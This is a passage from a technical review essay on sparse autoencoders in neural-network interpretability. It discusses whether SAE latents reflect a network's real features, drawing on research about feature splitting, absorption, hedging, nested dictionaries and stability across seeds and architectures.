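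*Case Study* comes close to this view under the heading "The instrument creates the object". It argues that other methods measure properties a network already has, whereas an SAE constructs the set of features it reports. But it presents this as a weakness of SAEs, and asks whether a different method would find the same features. Hindupur and colleagues write that an SAE "determines what can be seen at all". Yet they recommend designing SAEs to fit how a network organises its concepts, which presupposes that this organisation exists before anyone trains an SAE.

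The best argument for treating features as joint products of the network and the method is that latents change with the settings but are not arbitrary. A defender of this view should expect the changes to follow rules, just as Hall voltage is inversely proportional to the thickness of the strip. Without such rules the view has very little content, since every instrument's output depends partly on the instrument.

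Random seeds are a difficulty here. Anyone who sets up Hall's experiment correctly gets the voltage, but a latent that appears under one seed in ten isn't regular in this way. A defender could count only recurring latents as effects, or could treat a statistical regularity as the effect, such as the proportion of latents that two runs share.

### Statements from the laboratories

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) described features as "interpretable building blocks that the model uses in its computations". This wording suggests that features belong to the network and aren't just useful to the researcher, but it doesn't imply that the set of features is unique or that every feature is a single direction.

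Later statements mostly concern what to work on. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith, Neel Nanda and other members of Google DeepMind's team, described a move from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving safety problems directly. A year later, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into components. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety within about 18 months, and to studying networks at other levels of abstraction.

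A laboratory could make either change without believing that features are only useful descriptions. Lindsey's reasons include the need to investigate misbehaviour and the risk that more of models' reasoning will be missing from their written output. Someone who believes in a definite list of features could make the same changes for these reasons, because completing the list might take too long.

### What to expect from changes and interventions

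The atomic theory describes how activations are built up, but later layers might not use each feature separately. For a definite list and for subspaces or curved sets, the table's predictions about interventions therefore depend on the further assumption that the network computes with that structure. The entries for useful descriptions are looser because that view allows different dictionaries to be best for different tasks.

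| A feature is | Larger dictionary | Different seed | Different training text | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An item on the network's definite list | Common latents remain and rarer ones join them; broad latents that split can return | Common latents recur; over many runs, the number of distinct latents levels off | Latents for features common in both texts recur | Changing one feature has a specific effect, and matched latents have similar effects |
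| A subspace or curved set, or a piece of one | Latents divide the same set into narrower pieces | Individual latents may change, but groups of them span the same space | The pieces change with the parts of the set that the text covers, but the set remains | Moving along the set works better than pushing in one latent's direction |
| A useful description | The best size depends on the task | Different dictionaries may be equally useful | Text suited to the task gives more useful latents | Some latents give useful control, but no dictionary need be best for every purpose |
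| A joint product of network and instrument | Latents change with size in a regular way | With the other settings fixed, the effect recurs, either as particular latents or as a statistical regularity | Latents change with the text in a regular way | Effects depend on the network and on the settings that produced the latent |

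## What changes when the dictionary gets larger

If a network has a definite list of features, a larger dictionary should contain more of them. Researchers have found some growth of this kind, but also changes that are harder to interpret. A broad latent may split into narrower ones. A new latent may appear for a combination of properties that a smaller dictionary represents separately. A general latent may also stop firing on some of the cases it seems to describe.

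### Splitting

An early example of splitting involved base64, a way of writing binary files as strings of letters and digits. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found one latent for base64 text in a small dictionary and three in a larger one, as recounted in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025). Of the three, one fired on letters, one on digits, and one on strings that encode ordinary text.

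Splitting a latent lowers the reconstruction error. A single base64 latent has to add the same direction for letters and digits, even if their activations differ somewhat. Separate latents can fit each kind more closely, and if only one of them fires on each token, the representation stays just as sparse.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a large enough dictionary would reveal the network's "true features", and that small dictionaries summarise them. *do sparse autoencoders find true features*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, raises the less encouraging possibility that some of the narrow latents are combinations of features, which training produces because they make the code sparser.

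### Compound latents

Suppose that a network has two features with perpendicular directions e₁ and e₂, each of length one, and that the activations e₁, e₂ and e₁ + e₂ are equally common. A dictionary of e₁ and e₂ can reconstruct all three exactly. So can a dictionary that also contains the compound direction (e₁ + e₂)/√2, but it does so more cheaply:

| Activation | Coefficients using e₁ and e₂ | Coefficients with the compound added |
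|---|---|---|
| e₁ | 1 | 1 |
| e₂ | 1 | 1 |
| e₁ + e₂ | 1 and 1 | 1.41 |
| Average number of active latents | 1.33 | 1 |
| Average L1 cost | 1.33 | 1.14 |

The saving depends on the first two latents staying silent when the compound fires. An encoder can arrange this. If h₁ and h₂ are the amounts of e₁ and e₂ in the activation, it can compute

z₁ = ReLU(h₁ − h₂)

z₂ = ReLU(h₂ − h₁)

z₃ = ReLU(1.41(h₁ + h₂ − 1))

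This gives 0, 0 and 1.41 for e₁ + e₂, and 1, 0 and 0 for e₁ alone. A reply to the LessWrong post includes encoder weights of the same form.

This calculation does not depend on what the network does with e₁ and e₂. Even if later layers used each one separately and never responded to the combination, the compound would still make the code sparser. Finding a "red square" latent is therefore weak evidence that the network has a red-square feature, because an SAE could easily produce the latent without one.

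A compound can also take the place of a rare feature. Suppose a third feature always occurs alone, and the SAE has only three latents. Using the third latent for the compound lowers the loss by 0.59α each time the first two features occur together, where α is the weight of the L1 penalty. It raises the loss by about 1 − α each time the third feature occurs, because the SAE can no longer reconstruct that feature. With α = 0.1, the compound gives the lower total loss if the third feature is less than about a fifteenth as common as the pair.

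Peng and colleagues' atomic theory rules out compounds by assuming that the strengths of features vary freely. This variation reduces the saving from using a compound, but may not remove it under an L1 penalty. The activation e₁ + 0.5e₂ needs two latents with or without the compound. Its coefficients add up to 1.5 without the compound and 1.21 with it (0.71 of the compound and 0.5 of e₁). A TopK SAE would gain nothing here, because it limits the number of active latents, not the sum of their activations. The L1 saving would be smaller in practice, because an SAE's simple encoder can't compute the best coefficients for every mixture.

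### Canonical units

Leask and colleagues asked whether real SAEs find what they call canonical units. A set of units is canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents. They also used two public SAEs, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, for Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google.

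Leask and colleagues tested completeness by moving latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. If adding a latent reduces the reconstruction error, the smaller dictionary was missing something. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary probably already represented the same information, and the stitched SAE is now adding it twice. Trying every combination would take too long, so they classified each latent by its highest cosine similarity to any latent in the smaller dictionary. They called latents below a threshold novel latents and the others reconstruction latents. They set the threshold at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma because these values roughly separated the latents that reduced the error from those that increased it.

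One novel latent in the larger dictionary of 1,536 latents fired on the phrase "make sure". Its nearest neighbours among the smaller dictionary's 768 latents had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's squared error was 3.29 on text where this latent fired and 2.70 elsewhere. The larger SAE also had a higher error on that text, but the gap was half as big (2.52 against 2.23). Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%.

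Because reconstruction latents can't simply be added to the smaller dictionary, Leask and colleagues grouped similar latents across the two dictionaries and replaced each group's latents from the smaller one with those from the larger one. These swaps almost always reduced the number of active latents. Some groups showed ordinary splitting. In others, one latent from the larger dictionary resembled several from the smaller one, as a latent combining them would.

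Retraining alone doesn't seem to explain the novel latents. When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size, 94% of latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7. This test is more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's because it leaves out the encoder and allows several latents to share a counterpart.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether latents are atomic by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the directions in the first SAE's dictionary instead of on activations. The first SAE had 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents, used about four of them to rebuild each direction, and explained 55.47% of the variance in the directions. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. One for the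 Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities.

The labels carry information about the latents. Given the labels of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct latent out of five 73% of the time on a sample of 1,000, where guessing would give 20%. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE did only slightly worse.

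A meta-SAE will produce a sparse decomposition of any set of directions, so the 55% figure needs a comparison. In 768 dimensions, the best four out of 2,304 random directions would account for only about 5% of another random direction. Training would raise this, but probably not close to 55%, so the latents seem to share parts. Still, almost half of the variance remains unexplained, and the shared parts may not be indivisible. The meta-SAE has its own dictionary size and sparsity setting, and different choices might break "scientists" down further.

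These results count against the idea that a single SAE of the right size will find a canonical set of units, but they don't show that the network lacks such a set. Even if the network has one, a small dictionary could miss some of its units and a large dictionary could combine them, for the reasons already given. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and note that they studied only two models and no very large SAEs. They advise trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

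### Absorption

The direction of the Einstein latent partly represents words that begin with E. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can keep a more general latent from firing on some of the words it would otherwise detect. In an SAE with about 16,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, one latent seemed to detect words starting with S but did not fire on "short". A different latent, which fires on "short" and variants such as "SHORT", fired instead.

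Chanin and colleagues then checked whether the network still represented the first letter. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples, to find the direction for "starts with S". The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 to the probe's, about a fifth of the general latent's. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly as the general one, so it contributed about as much of the S direction. When the prompt asked for the word's first letter, ablating the "short" latent reduced the network's preference for S far more than ablating any other latent. If they first removed the S component from the latent's direction, ablating it had little effect. The network was therefore using the first letter of "short" as it does for other words, and only the general latent had a gap. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, because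 the specific latent has absorbed part of the general one's role.

Absorption also makes the code sparser. In their toy model, a parent feature p is present in 25% of activations, and a child feature c in 5%, always together with p. With a separate latent for each, the average L1 cost is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. Now let the encoder silence the parent latent whenever c is present, and change the child latent's direction to (p + c)/√2. The reconstruction is still exact, but the cost falls to

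0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 1.41 = 0.27

Chanin and colleagues prove that the loss keeps falling as more of the parent's direction moves into the child latent. Their proof lets that direction have a length greater than one, which lowers the loss further (0.25 instead of 0.27). The SAEs they trained on the toy model converged to this solution.

The absorbing latent is a compound, as in the earlier example, but it doesn't require an extra latent in the dictionary. Since c never occurs without p, no latent has to represent c alone. The toy model had four features and the SAE had four latents, so absorption can occur even when the dictionary is the right size. It also occurred in some less ideal cases. When the parent's strength varied a little, the parent latent still fired alongside the child, but at 0.22 instead of 1. When the child appeared without the parent 5% of the time, the parent latent fired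 at 0.67 if both were present.

A larger dictionary has room for more specific latents, so it offers more opportunities for absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) follows one case across dictionaries of different sizes for a small model trained on children's stories. In the dictionary with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In the dictionary with 1,000, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily" or "Sue", which had latents of their own.

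Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested on a language model, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports the same trend across the 26 letters. It also reports that in some very sparse ReLU SAEs, the best latents for a letter fired on only 9% to 70% of the relevant words, and no other latent had absorbed the missing ones. These SAEs had no latent for the letter. To diagnose absorption, researchers therefore have to find both a latent that fails to fire and another latent that carries the missing direction.

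Someone who sees latents as joint products of network and method should expect a regular trend like the one with size and sparsity. Yet it is hard to predict which words a latent will miss. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, calls the results "gerrymandered latents", after electoral districts with contrived boundaries. The sparsity penalty keeps the latent from activating on "short", although the network does use the word's first letter. A researcher who took the missing activation as evidence that the network ignores the letter would be reporting an artifact.

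### Finer pieces of a curve

Splitting could have another cause if some features are curved sets, like the circle for the days of the week. Bhalla and colleagues point out that an SAE can cover such a set with different latents for different regions once it has more latents for the set than the surrounding space has dimensions.

Suppose an SAE's latents are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1 and only the nearest one fires. The average squared error is about 0.065 with 7 latents, 0.017 with 14 and 0.004 with 28. Each doubling cuts the error to about a quarter, so adding latents always helps, but by less each time. The error keeps falling past seven latents even if the circle represents the seven days of the week. On a surface, halving the spacing in both directions takes about four times as many latents. The number of latents then depends on how many the SAE can spare, and is weak evidence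 of how many things the network represents.

Bhalla and colleagues looked for tiling in Llama 3.1 8B, using five SAE architectures. For calendar years, they found latents that each covered a limited range and overlapped with their neighbours. Most of the SAEs also had latents for the decade and latents for the last digit, which fired on every tenth year. To reconstruct a set such as the years, the SAEs needed many more latents than the set has dimensions, and these latents were partly redundant.

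These results support tiling but give less evidence about what happens as the dictionary grows. Bhalla and colleagues used only two dictionary sizes for Llama. In their tests on artificial shapes, they kept the dictionary at 512 latents and varied how many could be active. With very few active, the SAE broke each shape into pieces. With about four, a compact group of latents spanned the shape, and with many, redundant latents fired together. The geometry implies that a larger dictionary would divide a circle more finely, but their experiments don't isolate this effect.

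### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues argue that splitting and absorption are faults of the training objective that researchers can largely fix. Their Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries, each inside the next. The training loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all of them:

L = Σ ‖h − ĥ_m‖²

Here ĥ_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents only, and the sum runs over the chosen sizes m. In the main experiment, on Gemma 2 2B, the sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

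If the smallest dictionary has a latent for female words but none for "Lily", it reconstructs "Lily" badly when the general latent doesn't fire on that word. A "Lily" latent in a larger dictionary can't reduce that error, so training favors a general latent that keeps firing. Bussmann and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents on the children's-story model. It had latents for Lily and Sue, and its latent for female names had no gaps.

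On Gemma, they compared it with an ordinary SAE that also had about 40 active latents per token. The absorption rate on first letters fell from 0.49 to 0.05, and the average letter needed one latent instead of three. The latents also shared less with each other, since a meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance in their directions, compared with 55% for the ordinary SAE. However, explained variance fell slightly, from 72% to 70%.

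So two dictionaries can reconstruct the activations almost equally well but differ in whether a general latent covers a particular word. Reconstruction alone gives no good reason to prefer the dictionary whose general latent has no gaps. The ablation on "short" gives a better reason, because it showed the network using a general property in a case that the general latent missed.

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that a dictionary with too few latents mixes correlated features together, which the paper calls hedging. The small inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE are especially prone to this. In the paper's simplest example, an SAE has one latent for a parent feature and a child feature that is present in a fifth of the parent's cases. The best direction for that latent includes about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent, because reconstructing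 both features poorly gives a lower squared error than reconstructing one perfectly.

Hedging can be measured in real SAEs by adding 64 latents to a trained dictionary, continuing training, and checking how far the old latents move along the directions of the new ones. An old latent that had mixed in part of a missing feature should lose that part once the feature has its own latent. In tests on dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging was much worse at 4,096 and below, but no size was free of it. Because its latents can point in the wrong directions, a small dictionary is not just a less detailed summary of a large one.

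Absorption subtracts part of the child from the parent's encoder and hedging adds part of it, so the two errors can partly cancel. Chanin and colleagues gave the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. In a toy model, a weight of 0.25 recovered the features almost perfectly. On Gemma, a moderate reduction did better on several tests than the ordinary and Matryoshka designs, but Chanin and colleagues don't expect one setting to suit every latent. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee the same useful latents in every run.

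The experimenters knew the right answer when they chose the weight for the toy model, but for a language model they have to rely on tests such as the first-letter test, which already assume that certain general concepts belong in the dictionary. A nested SAE that passes these tests may also represent other concepts more accurately, but some of its hierarchy comes from the sizes and weights that researchers picked.

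### Maps at different scales

Pluralists such as Williams and colleagues could say that none of this is a problem, because no level of detail is the only correct one. A road map of France shows Lyon as a dot, and a street map of Lyon shows thousands of streets. Both maps can be correct even though they show different numbers of objects.

Ordinary splitting fits this comparison well. A single latent for words starting with L describes the same words as a pair of latents for capital and lowercase L, but in less detail. Chanin and colleagues found such a pair in Gemma and did not count it as a fault, since either version may be more useful for some purpose. The finer division of a circle also fits, as long as we don't treat the number of pieces as a fact about the network.

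Compound latents fit less well. A map could use a single symbol for "station with car park" and still put every station in the right place, but a reader who took each symbol to stand for a basic kind of building would be mistaken. Similarly, a compound latent can describe activations correctly without being a unit that the network uses.

Absorption doesn't fit the comparison with a difference in scale. A difference in scale would remove small towns everywhere by a consistent rule, whereas absorption removes whichever cases happen to have their own latents. It is like a road map of France that leaves out Lyon because the same atlas contains a street map of the city. The information is still in the atlas, and someone who knew about the practice could put Lyon back, but the road map is wrong and readers can't tell from the map itself. A pluralist can accept both a general and a specific description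 of a word, but should still reject a general latent that leaves out "short".

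## What recurs across random seeds and architectures

When only the random seed changes, the network, the training text and the loss stay the same. If a latent then fails to reappear, either one run missed a feature that the other found, or the loss has several solutions for the same activations.

### How many latents two runs share

Paulo and Belrose ran the Hungarian algorithm twice on each pair of SAEs, once to match encoder weights and once to match directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this test, SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their latents. Two SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, a much smaller open model, shared 42% of their 32,768 latents.

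Most pairs of latents were either similar or nearly unrelated. A latent for adverbs of frequency had a partner with a similarity of 0.97 and almost the same description. But a latent can be easy to describe and still have no close match in another run. One latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description picked out the right passages 86.5% of the time, yet its partner had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on fragments inside longer words.

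Latents on Pythia differ greatly in how likely they are to recur in another run. Paulo and Belrose trained eight further SAEs and found that about 35% of the latents were missing from all of them. If each run found a random part of a fixed list, so that every latent had the same 42% chance of turning up in another run, only about 1% (0.58⁸) would be missing from all eight.

How often a latent fires explains part of this, as the atomic theory predicts. The latents that fired most often recurred in every run, and those that fired least often recurred in none. But many latents without a partner fired more often than the average latent that recurred in every run. The share of latents unique to one run fell slowly as runs were added and seemed to level off above zero.

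Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a complete list of the features a network uses. They attribute this to the loss function, which has many local minima, meaning solutions that no small change to the weights can improve. Their results show that one dictionary is not a complete list, but they don't rule out that such a list exists, because training can reach different local minima even if it does.

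### Latents that nearly always or almost never recur

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often each latent recurs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active on each token. For each latent in one SAE, they calculated the fraction of the other 95 SAEs that had a latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if this fraction was at least 0.95 (at least 91 SAEs) and unstable if it was at most 0.05 (at most four).

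The average rate was about 0.75. By these definitions, 52.2% of latents were stable and 9.8% were unstable. Elsewhere the paper gives 44.7% and 8.0% for what appears to be the same set-up, so the exact figures are uncertain. As the number of training tokens rose from 10 million to 10 billion, the unstable share fell and then levelled off near 8%.

These SAEs agree much more than the ones on Llama, but the two studies differ in the network, the part of it they examined, the dictionary size and the test for a match. Dictionary size alone has no consistent effect. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries and suggested that SAEs diverge as they grow. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the share of unstable latents at layer 7 fell from 8.0% to 5.1% in GPT-2 but rose from 6.2% to 46.8% in Pythia.

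They also tested how much each group matters by setting latents' coefficients to zero. Unstable latents fire less often than stable ones (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44%) and less strongly, so the test removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing unstable latents still barely changed the explained variance, while removing stable ones lowered it a lot. When the reduced reconstructions were put back into GPT-2, removing stable latents also worsened its next-token predictions much more than removing unstable ones.

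This may be why some latents are unstable. If a latent hardly reduces the error, a run can learn an alternative instead with little effect on the loss. But the result doesn't show that stable latents are features of the network, since learning any prominent pattern in the activations would reduce the error, and every run would therefore tend to learn it.

Stable and unstable latents also fire on different kinds of text. Typical unstable latents fired on words beginning with "Tor" or "wr", and typical stable ones on reflexive pronouns or the phrase "no longer". Among latents with reasonably accurate descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in the descriptions of 38.9% of unstable latents and 11.3% of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%. GPT-5 correctly identified a latent's group from its description alone in 88 of 100 cases.

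### Unstable latents in a shared subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the directions of unstable latents effectively occupy about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for stable latents. The main directions of the unstable latents in one run also describe the unstable latents in other runs well. These findings fit the view that a network's real structure consists of subspaces, which each run divides differently.

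The subspace is so large, however, that some overlap is inevitable. A fixed subspace of 460 dimensions contains, on average, 60% of the squared length of a random direction in GPT-2's space. Better evidence comes from a classifier trained to recognise the unstable directions of one run. It did almost as well on other runs, with an F1 score (which penalises both misses and false alarms) of around 0.7. Labelling every latent unstable would score about 0.2.

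To see how a shared subspace could cause instability, they built activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly under every seed, but latents for the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. All 100 features were real, so a latent that doesn't recur may still come from a part of the activations that contains real features.

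Gerasimov and colleagues say this shows one way instability can arise, not that every unstable latent in a language model arises this way. The explanation also seems incomplete for the toy model. If each SAE had 20 latents spread around the plane, nearly all would have found a match, like the seven latents on the circle of weekdays. So either few latents lay in the plane, or most pointed partly out of it.

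### Agreement within and between architectures

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their measurements with other SAE designs on the same layer, again with 16,384 latents:

| Design | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
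| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

ReLU SAEs are by far the most stable, as Paulo and Belrose also found, but they reconstruct the activations less well. Weaker reconstruction doesn't fully explain their stability. The second ReLU SAE and the first TopK SAE have almost the same explained variance, yet the TopK SAE has about nine times the share of unstable latents. JumpReLU matches the best TopK reconstruction with a third of the instability. Within TopK, the unstable share rises steadily with the number of active latents. If latents are joint products of the network and the method, we would expect regular effects like this.

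The agreement among ReLU SAEs could mean that they find the network's features, or that the L1 penalty biases every run towards the same error. Absorption shows that the second is possible, because the SAEs in Chanin and colleagues' toy model converged on it, and training with more seeds would only have repeated the error.

Tests with known features give conflicting results about which SAE design is more accurate. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) built eight-dimensional activations from 16 features, with three active at a time. A TopK SAE with the correct k learned directions with an average similarity of 0.97 to the true ones, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) used 768 dimensions and about 60 active features, and got the opposite ranking. With 6,144 features, the ReLU SAE scored 0.97 and the TopK SAE 0.81. With 12,288,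 both did badly (0.37 and 0.18).

Choi and colleagues also found that agreement between runs had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy across all their methods and settings. But they had built every activation as a sum of a few fixed directions, so the correlation doesn't show how well agreement predicts accuracy when activations lack that structure.

Two methods can each be stable across seeds and still find different features. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary ReLU SAEs trained to reconstruct one layer of GPT-2 with SAEs trained to preserve the network's output and its activations at later layers. Each kind learned similar directions under different seeds, but one group of directions from the second kind had no close counterpart in the first. The two methods may find different subsets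 of the network's features. If not, some of the stable directions from at least one method are due to its training loss.

Agreement between architectures is better evidence that a feature belongs to the network than agreement between seeds, provided that the architectures make different assumptions. Hindupur and colleagues showed that ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs both need a flat boundary around a concept, while TopK SAEs don't. Finding a latent in both ReLU and TopK SAEs is therefore stronger evidence than finding it in both ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, though all three architectures assume sparsity.

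### What counts as the same latent

All these percentages depend on the threshold for a match, here a cosine similarity of 0.7. At that similarity, projecting one direction onto the other keeps only 49% of its squared length. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the threshold, the stable share fell and the unstable share rose for every design, but ReLU remained the most stable, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK.

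Song and colleagues avoid a threshold by averaging the similarities of all matched pairs. They report about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on a language model and call this high consistency. An average of 0.80 could mean that every pair has a similarity of 0.80, so all of them pass the usual threshold, or that half have a similarity of 1 and half 0.6, so only half pass. Their score therefore can't be compared directly with Paulo and Belrose's 30%. The two studies also disagree about whether TopK SAEs are more or less stable than standard ones, and nobody has fully explained why. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) mention one suggestion in *Ablating Archetypes*, that the SAEs differed in how many latents never fire.

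They also point out that cosine similarity can be misleading when activations lie far from the origin. The vectors (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) have a similarity of 0.9, but only because they share a large first entry. If we subtract the common part, (3, 0, 0), the remaining vectors are perpendicular. Brzozowski and Chung recommend subtracting the average activation before training. On Pythia, this reduced the average similarity between the centres of activation clusters from 0.36 to almost zero.

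Another option is to define "the same latent" by what it does. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, worked with DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that process images. He removed a latent's contribution at one layer and recorded how the network's output changed, then did the same with the matched latent from another run. A pair passed if

‖δ′ − δ‖² / ‖δ‖² ≤ 0.25

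where δ and δ′ are the two changes, with the squared lengths summed over many images. Across three set-ups, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed. In the first, 512 pairs had similarities above 0.7 for both directions and encoder weights, yet 208 of them failed. Changing the limit from 0.25 to 0.1 or 0.5 moved the 12% figure to 7.5% or 16.3%.

Some simple geometry explains why 0.7 is too lenient for this purpose. At the layer where Li removes the latents, the same error equals

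1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine similarity of the directions, ρ measures how similarly the two latents fire, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. For given c and ρ, the smallest possible error at this layer is 1 − c²ρ². With c = 0.7 this is 0.51 even if the latents fire in perfect proportion, so the pair can't meet a limit of 0.25. To meet it, c must be at least 0.87. The error at this layer correctly predicted the output result for about 99% of pairs, although it isn't the same as the error at the output.

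The pairs that passed are unlikely to be coincidences. When Li shuffled the matches between latents, none of 4,608 pairs passed, and none passed when the second SAE had random directions. Li also tried to imitate each latent with a weighted combination of all the latents in the other SAE. Among pairs with a similarity of 0.7 or less, this produced no more than 11 passes in any set-up. So researchers usually can't use latents from another run to reproduce the effect of removing an unstable latent, even where unstable latents span a shared subspace.

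### Comparisons with other methods

Retraining can reveal variation between runs but not a bias that every run shares, so researchers also need to look for the same structure by other means. PCA is a useful comparison because it doesn't assume sparsity. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) applies both methods to a neutrino physics network. The tenth principal component combined the quality and brightness of a signal, and the SAE showed a similar structure, with separate latents for clean and auxiliary activity. The paper takes this agreement as evidence that the structure comes from the network's activations rather than the SAE. This seems right for the structure as a whole, but only the SAE divided it into separate parts.

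Some agreement between SAEs and PCA arises because both are fit to reduce squared error. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports that SAEs of various sizes and sparsities contain two latents pointing in opposite directions along the first principal component. Other latents mostly don't line up with the top five components. We should expect both methods to find the direction in which activations vary most, whether or not the network uses it.

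*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, compares 128 SAE latents with 128 PCA directions, both computed from embeddings of the posts. Of the SAE latents, 76 had a single counterpart among the PCA directions, 42 corresponded to a split or merged version, and 10 had none. The features most important to the study, such as one for therapy, also appeared with k-means, which sorts vectors into clusters and represents each by its centre. Bhalla and colleagues note that SAEs treat a concept as a direction, while clustering methods treat it as a point. Agreement between the two is therefore more impressive than agreement between two SAEs, though here it may reflect what people wrote about rather than how the network works.

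The match is looser for independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the distribution of activations is far from a bell curve. *ICA Lens* (2026) finds that many ICA components of language models have a fairly similar SAE latent, but many others have no close match. ICA is also a less independent check than PCA, because SAEs look for properties that are usually absent, and such properties produce distributions far from a bell curve.

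Choi and colleagues made a closer comparison by removing the encoder. Their method searches for the best sparse code for each activation separately, then re-estimates the coefficients without the L1 penalty. It also discourages latents that fire together from having similar directions. On CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, a ReLU SAE had one latent for beer bottles. Five latents from the new method had similarities above 0.7 to it and fired on narrower things, such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. A count of matches would treat the beer-bottle latent as found again five times, even though the methods differ on whether there is one feature here or five.

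In these comparisons, other methods often confirm that the activations have structure where an SAE finds it, but they give much less support to the particular latents the SAE divides it into. An SAE can also miss structure. In the neutrino network, a probe trained on labelled examples predicted errors in the estimated direction of a particle very well, but no single latent passed the study's tests for predicting them.

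### Methods that raise stability

Researchers can easily make SAEs agree without learning anything about the network. For example, freezing every dictionary at the same random directions would make all runs match perfectly. A method that raises stability is informative about the network only if the runs could have ended up with different dictionaries.

Archetypal SAEs, which Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Archetypal SAE*, fail this test in the form that Brzozowski and Chung examined. Each direction must stay within a small deviation of a weighted average of k-means cluster centres. Every run used the same centres and started with them as its dictionary, so the runs agreed perfectly before training. When Brzozowski and Chung gave the runs different starting dictionaries on Pythia, the average distance between runs (one minus the cosine similarity of nearest neighbours) fell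 to 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs. An ordinary SAE that started from the cluster centres was also more stable than the archetypal one. These tests used one layer of one language model and one class of images, but they show that the shared starting point was enough to produce the reported stability.

Gerasimov and colleagues built an ensemble by pooling the latents of several SAEs, removing near-duplicates and keeping the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief further training, this dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. The procedure selects latents that separate runs had already found, so it doesn't force the runs to agree, but it would keep any error that TopK SAEs share. Some of the selected latents became less stable during the further training, which suggests that rarely recurring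 directions can help with reconstruction.

Other methods put the latents in order. Gerasimov and colleagues describe a method by Wang and colleagues that trains nested lists of latents, much as a Matryoshka SAE does. The ordering leaves fewer equally good dictionaries for different runs to reach. A related design that trains one dictionary for several levels of sparsity cut the unstable share on GPT-2 from 9.8% to 2.8%, but also lowered explained variance from 0.892 to 0.876. Such an order may help an SAE find the network's features if they form a hierarchy, but if they don't, it will make every run impose the same hierarchy.

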